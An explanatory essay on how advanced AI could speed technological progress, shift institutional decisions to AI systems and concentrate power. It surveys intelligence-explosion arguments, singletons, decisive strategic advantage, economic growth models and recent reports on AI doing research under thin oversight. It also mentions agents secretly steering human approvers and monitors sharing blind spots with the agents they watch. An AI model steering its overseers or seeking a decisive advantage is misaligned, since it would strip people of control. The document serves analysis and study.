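# How advanced AI could change the pace of progress, institutional decision-making and the concentration of power

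## The three claims and the terms they use

Economists, philosophers, computer scientists and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have studied some of the effects that advanced AI could have, often working separately. Their arguments support three claims. The first is that AI that can do research will make technological progress much faster. The second is that important decisions that people now take in companies and governments will pass to machines, or to organisations in which people and machines decide together. The third is that a few people, or a few machines, will gain control over everyone else and keep it.

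None of these claims implies the others. AI could make science much faster in a country where an elected government leaves every important decision to people, and a dictator could use today's AI to consolidate power without any general speed-up. But the claims are connected, mainly because people think and confer no faster than they used to. If technology advances ten times as fast, people have a tenth of the time to decide how to respond, and leaving the decision to a machine becomes more tempting.

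Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Neither term has a sharp boundary. The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, treats intelligence as a cluster of capacities that may be independent of each other, and quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's verdict that AGI is a "barely coherent" concept. This is a fair reason not to name a day on which AGI arrives, since AI may outdo the best mathematicians well before it can run a small office. The objection matters less for the three claims, which depend on AI doing particular kinds of work, such as research, administration or policing.

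### What would make each claim true

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, supplies a usable test for the speed-up, which is whether a hundred years of technological progress, at roughly the rate of the last century, happens within ten years. The paper illustrates that pace by replaying history from 1925 at ten times its real speed. Around 200 days then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Since people themselves would not speed up, the paper also gives a second, probably more accurate comparison, in which technology keeps its real dates but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

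Progress in AI itself is distinct from wider progress and easier to measure. The research group Epoch AI keeps an index of how capable the best models are. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change of pace in April 2024. This is good evidence that AI is improving faster, but it supports the wider claim only if fields such as medicine, energy and materials speed up as well.

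The claim about decisions is harder to define, because people already delegate a great deal of work while staying in charge of it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) examines what people want from AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Its participants judged separately how much work an agent should do, how closely they should stay involved, how far the agent should lead, and who should have authority over consequential decisions. Of these, only authority determines whether a decision has passed to a machine.

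*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides authority into setting direction (which questions to study, which experiments to run) and authorisation, which means approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse, such as releasing a new model. The claim holds for an organisation when AI systems do both on important matters and people no longer judge those matters for themselves. A human signature does not show that people are still exercising their own judgement. The report cites a trial in which participants chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. It suggests checking human approvers by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and counting how many they reject.

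The claim about control concerns both how concentrated it becomes and how long it lasts, and the second part is harder to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people who survive, and may even prosper, as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence on machines or a temporary loss of control does not meet this standard. The same standard can be applied to rule by a small group. If a general strike could still bring down a junta, its control is concentrated but not permanent. Nobody can observe permanence directly, so the evidence has to concern which ways of reversing the situation remain open. Researchers use the word lock-in for an event after which an important feature of the long-run future is much less open than before.

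### What drives AI progress

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training until the model's outputs are good. Models have improved for three main reasons. Developers use more compute, which is the processing power used to train and run AI and to test new ideas for it. They find better algorithms, which get better results from the same compute. They also train models further after the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, and equip them to reason at length, use tools and follow instructions.

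*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* put rough figures on each of these in early 2025. Compute in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance to about a third each year. Together, these give growth of more than ten times a year in "effective" compute, the amount a developer would have needed with the old methods. For the gains after the first stage, the paper uses an informal estimate of another factor of three from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. That brings the total to more than thirty times a year, though the last factor is the least certain of the three. Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect of such growth. GPT-2, from 2019, wrote grammatical sentences that meant almost nothing. GPT-4, from 2023, took somewhere between 100,000 and a million times as much effective compute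 and could answer sophisticated questions about science and law.

Once a developer has trained a model, copying it costs almost nothing. The model's weights are a file, which the developer can load onto as many chips as it can get, giving each copy different work. Human skill spreads more slowly because every new surgeon, for example, needs many years of training. The number of copies that developers can run has also grown very quickly. In late 2022, a million tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) from GPT-3.5 cost $20. Less than three years later, a million tokens from a better model cost about $0.04, so the price fell roughly tenfold each year. Over the same period, the stock of chips for running models grew about 2.5-fold each year. Together, these trends could support 25 times as many copies each year at a given level of ability.

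The number of human researchers, by comparison, grows about 4% a year. The paper's statement that AI thinking grows more than 500 times faster than human thinking is a ratio of these growth rates, about 2,400% against 4%, and doesn't measure how much research AI already does. These trends will also meet limits. In the paper's forecast, the largest training runs will run short of electric power after growing by about another factor of 10,000.

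A result from September 2026 showed what copies can do together. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 AI agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The agents found that the equations can sometimes "blow up", and the proof passed a formal check in the programming language Lean. The run took 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, which one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time, by Pistillo and colleagues' rough estimate. Copying also reproduces a model's weaknesses along with its skills, so a second copy is a weaker check than a second person would be. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch.

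### Organisations and machines as decision-makers

The claims about decisions and control treat companies and states as things that can have aims of their own. In List's basic sense, an agent has states that represent how things are, has states that represent how things should be, and can act on the second in light of the first. A company plausibly meets all three conditions, so saying that it has aims need not be a figure of speech. Its accounts and forecasts work as beliefs, its targets work as goals, and its staff act on both.

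The sceptic answers that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for the intentions of some managers and shareholders. List replies that if the best theories of a thing's behaviour need to assume it has goals, that is a provisional reason to think it does. Economists predict what firms do by modelling them as rational pursuers of profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. The argument covers only organised bodies. It excludes crowds of pedestrians and workers who strike together, because facts about the individuals fully explain what these groups do.

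In *Group agency*, List and Pettit defend the stronger view that such bodies are agents over and above their members. An example helps explain this. Suppose a board of three will build a factory only if demand is high and costs are low. Ana believes both. Ben believes that demand is high but costs are not low, and Carla believes that costs are low but demand is not high. Each condition has majority support, but two of the three directors oppose building. If the board votes on each condition separately and builds if both pass, the company will build a factory that most of its directors think is a mistake. If the directors voted directly on whether to build, they would reject it. The decision therefore depends on both their opinions and the voting procedure. None of this requires that a company be conscious or have feelings.

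This matters for AI because an organisation's procedures do not need people in every post. List describes organisations as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social "hardware", and expects the boundary between social and electronic hardware to blur. A hybrid institution is an organisation in which people and AI systems share the decision-making. It can replace its staff with software one post at a time while keeping its name, legal standing and targets. In *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, the economist Anton Korinek (2026) groups AI with governments, corporations and markets, older artificial entities that made enormous scale possible and also developed "interests of their own".

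Korinek sets out the move from tool to actor in four steps:

| Step | Division of labour | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A person decides, AI computes | Spreadsheets, optimisation |
| Adviser | AI recommends, a person approves | Credit scoring, search ranking |
| Delegated agent | A person sets objectives, AI decides | Algorithmic trading, ad pricing |
| Autonomous actor | AI interprets or sets objectives | Frontier AI systems and AGI, with a question mark |

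The steps measure a system's authority, which is separate from its ability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can deliberately choose how autonomous an agent is, whatever its capability. A trading program with no understanding of the world may buy and sell all day without anyone's approval, while a far more capable model drafts memos for a person to sign. The last step differs in kind from the earlier ones because it depends on who chooses the goal. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, divide agency into seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, each of which can vary in degree. They note that people still specify most of the goals of AI systems, and that the systems' own freedom is mainly in how they form sub-goals and carry out plans.

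AI companies have gone furthest along these steps, in their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured ran without people, but oversight is thin. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and about 50 reach a human reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues judge that companies have handed over decision-making least, since people still set the broad direction of research and approve releases. By the stricter test of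 authority, these companies have therefore handed over only a little, even though AI does much of the work.

### Power and the need for cooperation

In the claim about control, power means the ability to get outcomes despite opposition. A government that collects a tax people resent has power, and so does a company that closes a plant over its workers' protests. Intelligence and wealth count only so far as they produce this ability, so a mediocre general with a loyal army has far more power than a brilliant adviser whom everyone can ignore.

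So far, nobody has held much power alone. Rulers need soldiers, police, tax collectors and clerks, and owners need managers and workers. Any of these people can refuse, stall, leak information or leave. Their cooperation doesn't imply consent, since many cooperate for pay or out of fear, and brutal governments have lasted for decades. But rulers are still limited by the need to keep enough followers willing. A rifle makes a soldier more dangerous but doesn't remove the need for soldiers, whereas AI that could do the followers' work would loosen that limit.

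One reply is that AI also depends on people to make the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres. That reply is strong for now, but it weakens if AI and robots take over that work too. Even before then, AI may depend on far fewer people than make up an army and a civil service.

### Feasible, likely and good

Writers on this subject make three kinds of claim, which readers, and sometimes the writers themselves, confuse. A feasibility claim is about what could happen at all. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. It says that current trends lead to this point given enough compute, and adds that it is "not inevitable", which leaves open how likely it is.

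*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives roughly even odds that AI improving its own software would produce accelerating progress, and calls a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. The forecast is conditional on developers continuing to scale up AI without a collective agreement to slow down. Governments and companies can change that condition, so the forecast could turn out false even if the reasoning behind it was sound.

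Whether any of this would be good is a separate question. The same paper does not claim that fast progress would be worse than slow progress, only that people would struggle to keep up with it. Arguments go wrong when they confuse these kinds of statement. Competition may make companies likely to hand decisions to machines, but that does not show that customers or citizens would be better off. A permanent dictatorship would be awful, but that does not make it improbable. Even if a machine would perform a task better, it may not be good to hand the task over. The participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* weighed trust and financial benefit, but they also wanted to keep a part in some activities because they valued doing them.

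## 1965 to 2014: self-improving machines and a single world authority

The term "intelligence explosion", for a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Turing had already said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", according to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Good supplied a mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses everybody at every intellectual activity. His argument runs as follows:

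1. People will build such a machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine will be a better designer than any person.
3. People managed to design this machine, so a better designer can design a machine better still.
4. The improved machine will be a better designer again, and will improve on itself by at least as much.
5. Repeating this takes machine intelligence far beyond ours.

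The fourth step is uncertain, although Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It assumes that improvements do not get harder as machines get better. A machine that beats people at design may well produce one successor better than itself, but that successor may then face a much harder design problem.

The argument assumes that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis in *The Singularity* (2010). If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the machines are over a hundred times as intelligent as the first after 49 generations. But Chalmers also describes a case where a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Machines would still keep designing better machines, but their intelligence would never rise more than about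 21% above its starting point, so there would be no explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, rejects Chalmers's defence of the argument on the grounds that its growth assumptions are scientifically implausible.

Anyone who doubts that intelligence is a single thing can restate the argument with a narrower ability, such as programming. Systems that program well might write systems that program better. Other abilities would then improve only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for science than for happiness.

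Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had described the process more concretely. He expected the main difficulty to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People would educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but bet against it.

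Good's dates were the only part of this that anyone could test at the time. Both 1978 and 2000, the date Chalmers gives for Good's later forecast, passed without anyone building the machine. These failures count against Good's judgement of how hard the first machine would be to build, but not against the fourth step, which concerns what happens after it is built.

Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that once minds greater than ours drive progress, all progress will speed up, including progress in making still greater minds. He compared the change to the arrival of human thought. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people adapt faster because they can try out actions in their heads first. Vinge thought a much faster mind would leave people behind in the same way. He expected people to have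 the technical means to create such minds within thirty years, and the human era to end soon afterwards.

Vinge based his predicted date for the singularity largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Chalmers thought hardware was a poor guide because the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. Both were partly right, since compute and algorithms have each contributed a great deal to progress since 2010. Vinge also believed that human competitiveness made the singularity impossible to prevent, but that people could still choose the conditions in which it began.

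### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson arrived at a similar speed-up from the history of the world economy, with no theory of machine intelligence. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took 54 estimates of world output stretching back two million years and fitted curves to them. In his account the economy spends long periods in one "mode", doubling at a steady rate, and very rarely a faster mode takes over. His preferred version has three:

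| Mode | Time for world output to double | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging ("hunting") | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 144 times |

When Hanson wrote, the economy was doubling about every 15 years, which he attributed to the unfinished move from farming to industry.

Hanson assumed that the next jump in growth would resemble the earlier ones, which had shortened the economy's doubling time by factors of 144 and 246. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives about 16 days and nine days. A world economy that doubled every 16 days would grow more than a millionfold in a year. Hanson found it hard to see in detail how this could happen, but noted that a forecast of farming or industry would once have seemed just as fantastic. He suggested that the cause might be computers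 that could replace most human labour.

Hanson also checked his method, which hardly anyone else in this period did, by refitting the curves to data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions with what happened next. World output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. A version with four modes predicted 35-fold growth, while the three-mode version he preferred predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry about forty years too late. He concluded that the method was better at predicting growth rates than dates. The test was fair, but because industry had already begun by 1900, it showed only that the model could follow a change in progress, not that it could predict a new mode.

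Three modes provide only two jumps to generalise from, though Hanson added a third by counting the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. The older output figures are also population estimates, converted by assuming that most people lived near subsistence. Small changes in method greatly changed the predicted length of the next doubling time. In June 1998 Hanson gave it as between one month and four years. The May 2000 version gave it as weeks, and by December of that year Hanson wrote that the evidence "weakly" suggested days. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the record might instead reflect continuous acceleration, with no separate modes. But Hanson had found that the best continuously accelerating curve of the simplest kind fitted much worse, and had output becoming infinite in 2004.

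### The singleton

In 1962, Good argued that there should eventually be only one ultraintelligent machine, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would decide to join together, and he called this a possible route to world government.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the general idea a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a tyranny or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Even a moral code would qualify if everyone accepted it and punished those who broke it. People living under a singleton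 could pursue very different goals, as they do in a liberal democracy, and a machine might only keep the peace, so quietly that they hardly noticed it.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He extended the trend of people moving from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. (The trend is not uniform, since the United Nations has grown from 51 member states to 193.) Better surveillance, lie detection and AI might make a singleton easier to run, although cryptography might make a centralised one harder. A catastrophe could build support for one, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. Or one group could gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough and use it to stop everyone else from catching up. Because the forecast sets no date, no observation could refute it.

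The main benefit Bostrom saw was an end to problems that independent powers can't solve, such as arms races and a race to colonise space that uses up resources everybody could have shared. The danger is that if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. Today a badly run country falls behind its rivals, loses people to emigration and may be invaded, and its citizens can see that others live better. A singleton would have no rivals, so none of these corrections would work on it. That lack of rivals produces both the benefit and the danger, so even a benevolent founder cannot keep one and entirely discard the other, though Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within it. He added that surveillance and other security technology might make a singleton permanently stable, a possibility that researchers examined in detail only from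 2022.

### Would one project pull far ahead?

In late 2008 Hanson debated this on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected a machine to improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had any chance.

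Hanson's real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who had a similar idea in 1962. Engelbart's team built early versions of tools that hundreds of millions of people later used, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thought better foresight would have made little difference, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights. These usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a small team working alone falls behind.

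Hanson also wrote that a winning project gains a larger lead when success depends on a few crucial design choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. The lead is smaller when rivals can copy the winner, when they share technical standards, or when they need to buy from each other. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier breakthroughs in the history of life mainly because information had become much harder to keep secret.

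Yudkowsky replied that throughout this history people had improved their tools and their science, but their brains had stayed the same. Engelbart's mouse did not make his team more intelligent designers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve the designer itself, so he saw no reason why its growth should follow Hanson's curves. To the objection that improvements might become exponentially harder, he answered that natural selection had produced human intelligence under roughly constant pressure, without needing exponentially more time for each step.

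Hanson objected that this was a new and untested theory, whereas he was relying on what economists already knew about innovation. The objection is reasonable, but Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about machines that do their own research. The thousands of small insights had to come from a large community because one team could not produce them, but a project with enough copies of a capable AI might be able to produce them itself.

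Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what sharing could achieve. Yudkowsky described three kinds of technology. In the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody can take over, even if rivals share nothing. In the second, progress is steeper, and a project that keeps its discoveries to itself pulls ahead, but sharing prevents this. He put AI in the third and most extreme kind, where projects may share everything up to some date and one of them then makes a discovery that lets it take over the world. Hanson worried that such talk could cause the conflict it described, since a group that expects its rivals to seek total victory has a reason to seek it first. Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen with the second kind of technology, but denied that AI was of that kind.

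Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn the dispute into a question with a numerical answer. He used the example of a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one further neutron and grows if it leads to more than one. In the first reactor, in 1942, the figure was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. For AI, the corresponding number is how much further improvement a system gets by applying its improved thinking to research. If the number is well below one, AI soon stops improving itself. If it is slightly above one, growth resembles that of today's economy, and if it is far above one, there is an intelligence explosion.

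Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the curve it believed in and say which facts would prove that curve wrong. Some evidence was available from the evolution of human ancestors, the progress of chess programs and the record of computer chips. Nobody could measure the number itself, because no AI was yet doing measurable research.

### Bostrom's formula and the length of the lead

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* separated two things that this single number combines. Brundage (2015), in a review, describes the book as covering the paths to superintelligence, the likelihood of catastrophe by default and strategies for avoiding it. Between the paths and the dangers, Bostrom asks how quickly AI would pass from human level to far beyond it, and gives this formula:

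**rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to make an improvement of a given size. People supply most of the effort at first, but the system can take over more of its own design as it improves.

Suppose the system already does all the work, its optimisation power equals its ability, and both start at 1. If recalcitrance stays at 2, the system gains half its current ability each year. If recalcitrance is twice the system's ability, it rises in proportion to optimisation power, so the system gains 0.5 every year. If recalcitrance is twice the square of the system's ability, each gain is smaller than the last.

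| Year | Constant recalcitrance | Rising in step with ability | Rising with the square of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 6.0 | 3.4 |

The three systems are identical after one year and far apart after ten, so early results would not show which path a real system was on. Even with constant recalcitrance, ability grows by only a steady 50% a year. For that rate to rise, recalcitrance would have to fall, or effort would have to grow faster than ability, perhaps because people bought the system more computers. The formula clarifies the disagreement but does not settle it, because in 2014 nobody could measure recalcitrance for an AI that designed AI. Estimates of the returns to such research came only later.

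The faster AI improves, the more power a head start can give. Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate, and one is six months ahead. If ability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times. In 2008, Yudkowsky gave the example of a one-day lead held by digital researchers who soon run 100,000 times faster than people. At that speed, they would do more than 270 years of thinking in a day.

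Bostrom expected that if AI went from human level to superintelligence within days, one project would probably get there before the others had properly started. If it took decades, rivals would have time to copy, spy and hire away staff, and several projects would probably advance together. A transition lasting months or years could produce either outcome. Leads in past technological races have often been between a few months and a few years, but the speed of the AI transition was unknown.

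A large lead in ability may also not lead to domination. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not take over the world, either because it had too few bombs or because its government did not want to. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that a technological lead might give a project the option of becoming a singleton, but that what it did with that option would depend on its goals.

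## From 2015: growth models with automated research

In 2014 nobody could put numbers into Bostrom's formula, but economists had a similar equation for the whole economy and decades of data to fit it to. From 2015 they began to work out what such equations imply when machines do more and more of the work, including research. Most of this literature is about productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. In the long run, productivity rises mainly because people discover better ways of doing things.

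### How research becomes growth

Economists describe those discoveries with an "idea production function". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses this version:

**growth rate of technology = α × S^λ ÷ A^β**

A is the level of technology, S is research effort (total research-relevant thinking, measured as the equivalent number of human researchers) and α is a constant. The two exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

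The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, since people who do research at the same time often try the same things. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. The paper sets λ at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers speed up progress only about 32 times. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. At the paper's value of 2.4, each doubling of the level of technology cuts the growth that a given number of researchers can produce to less than a fifth of what it was. This fits the historical record, in which the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate.

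If technology grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant, which means that S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, and the second at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting these equal gives:

**growth rate of technology = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research effort**

Human research effort grows about 4% a year, so technology should grow at 0.75 ÷ 2.4 × 4%, or 1.25% a year. Jones's (2022) review calls this proportionality between the two growth rates the essence of "semi-endogenous" growth theory. The theory has that name because research drives growth inside the model, but growth ultimately depends on how quickly the supply of researchers expands.

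A one-time increase in the number of researchers therefore does not make growth permanently faster. Suppose a country doubles its researchers overnight and then goes back to adding 4% a year. Progress is 68% faster at first, but ideas get harder to find and the rate falls back to 1.25% a year. The country's technology ends up about 24% better than it would have been. Progress stays fast only if research effort keeps growing fast. Human populations cannot grow fast enough to sustain this, but the number of copies of an AI model perhaps can.

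The exponents are uncertain because duplication and harder ideas have similar effects on the data. Assuming no duplication, the same historical data give a β of 3.1. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication to less able people entering research as the profession grows. Copies of a model do not get less able, so λ might be closer to 1 for AI. But identical copies may be more likely than people to have the same idea, which would lower λ.

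### Tasks that machines cannot do

Nordhaus argued in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) that cheaper computing does not by itself make an economy grow faster. The cost of a standard computation had fallen by 53% a year since 1940, yet American productivity growth had, if anything, slowed since the middle of the twentieth century. Computing cannot replace goods such as food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials.

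The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, firms respond to cheaper computing by using so much more of it that its share of their spending rises. Computing gradually comes to dominate production, and the whole economy starts to grow as fast as its fastest-improving part. When the elasticity is below 1, firms use more computing but spend a smaller share of their budgets on it, and the scarce inputs limit growth. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and computing that improved by 10% a year. Growth looked ordinary for decades, then became extremely rapid after about 70 years.

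Nordhaus proposed seven tests of whether the American economy was on such a path. Five were negative, including tests for faster productivity growth and faster wage growth. The other two were positive, because capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising. At those rates, though, growth of 20% a year was about a century or more away. The data ended by 2014, before AI could do much of anyone's job, so while they are good evidence about computers as tools, they are weak evidence about AI that replaces workers.

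Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explained how growth could have stayed so steady through two centuries of automation. In their model, the economy consists of many tasks, each done by either people or machines, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. Automating a task makes its product cheaper, so people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on what still requires human work. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Farming is the standard example, having become so productive that it now accounts for less than 1% of American output.

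In one version of the model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy approaches full automation without reaching it, growth stays constant, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income from a shrinking share of tasks. Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research. If discoveries need a step that only people can do, automating all the other steps may not produce explosive growth.

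### When the models explode

The outcome changes if AI can do everything workers do. If an entire economy were duplicated, with every factory and every worker, output should at least double, since the copy can do whatever the original does. Doubling research as well makes output more than double, because both economies can use the same inventions. This doesn't cause runaway growth today because countries don't produce more people as they get richer. An economy with AI workers could spend its extra output on more of them, which would raise output again, and growth would speed up with each round.

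Tom Davidson's 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found a historical precedent for this loop. For thousands of years, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, until richer families began to have fewer children around 1900. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year and gave it a 30% chance of happening this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

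Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how strong the feedback loop must be for growth to accelerate. Under the usual estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find, doubling all machines and AI workers, with no new ideas, must raise output by at least 60%. Output would normally be expected to double. Fixed supplies of land, energy or other inputs would make the gain smaller, but growth would still accelerate unless they brought it below 60%.

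They also showed that growth could reach 30% a year with no new ideas at all, if AI workers were cheap enough. Using a common estimate of the human brain's computing power, they put the cost of hardware for one AI worker at about $15,000 in 2023. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its income could expand its workforce fast enough. If the brain does ten times as much computation as estimated, which is plausible, the result no longer holds at 2023 prices. But the price of computation was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall tenfold in eight or nine years.

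Partial automation could also produce a large one-off gain. Suppose machines make some tasks practically free, and the people who used to do them move to whatever is left. If a tenth of all tasks remain, each gets ten times as many workers. Output rises by at least ten times, and by more if the cheap tasks can partly stand in for the scarce ones. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives these multiples:

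| Tasks people still do | No substitution between tasks | Elasticity of 1/3 | Elasticity of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

These are upper limits, since no machine is infinitely productive. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers. The growth rate also depends on how long the gains take. A hundredfold gain would mean growth of about 30% a year if it took 18 years, but only about 12% if it took 40.

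Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so an economy could automate steadily for decades and gain little until near the end. Erdil and Besiroglu thought this made explosive growth hard to avoid if full automation is possible. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warned against confidence in that number because it relies on applying the models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

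Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, start from the same kind of model but expect a much slower transition. They call tasks "weak links" because output can never exceed what the scarcest one allows. They read American data since 1950 as showing that automation raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines that improve at least three percentage points a year faster. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of later productivity growth in private business would not have happened. The weakest part of this evidence is the set of dates when machines took over each task, which came from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an approach the paper itself calls "heroic".

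If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in their simulation reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, with incomes reaching infinity around 2060. Critics object mainly to the dates. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% in 2040, compared with 13% in the model's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come earlier than the model allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

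Both sides therefore expect gains to be slow while people remain essential to many tasks and enormous if people stop being essential. The economic models do not predict when that will happen, because it depends on what AI can do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Curing a disease requires every step to work, while an attacker with a very capable AI needs to break only one link, such as a bank's security.

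### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse used the idea production function to ask what it would take to fit a hundred years of technological progress into ten. They assumed that the decade would begin soon after AI did as much research-relevant thinking as all human researchers combined, which they thought was likely by 2045.

For progress to run ten times as fast for ten years, annual growth would have to rise from its normal 1.25% to 12.5%. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, an immediate tenfold speed-up takes about 21.5 times as much research effort. Ideas then become harder to find at ten times the previous rate, so research effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to maintain the faster pace. Over ten years, that growth multiplies research effort by another 29, bringing the total to about 620 times the original level.

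In practice, effort would build up over the decade instead of jumping at the start, so the paper rounds the requirement to one doubling a year, or about a thousandfold over ten years. Solving the equation for smooth growth gives a stricter requirement of about 2,700-fold.

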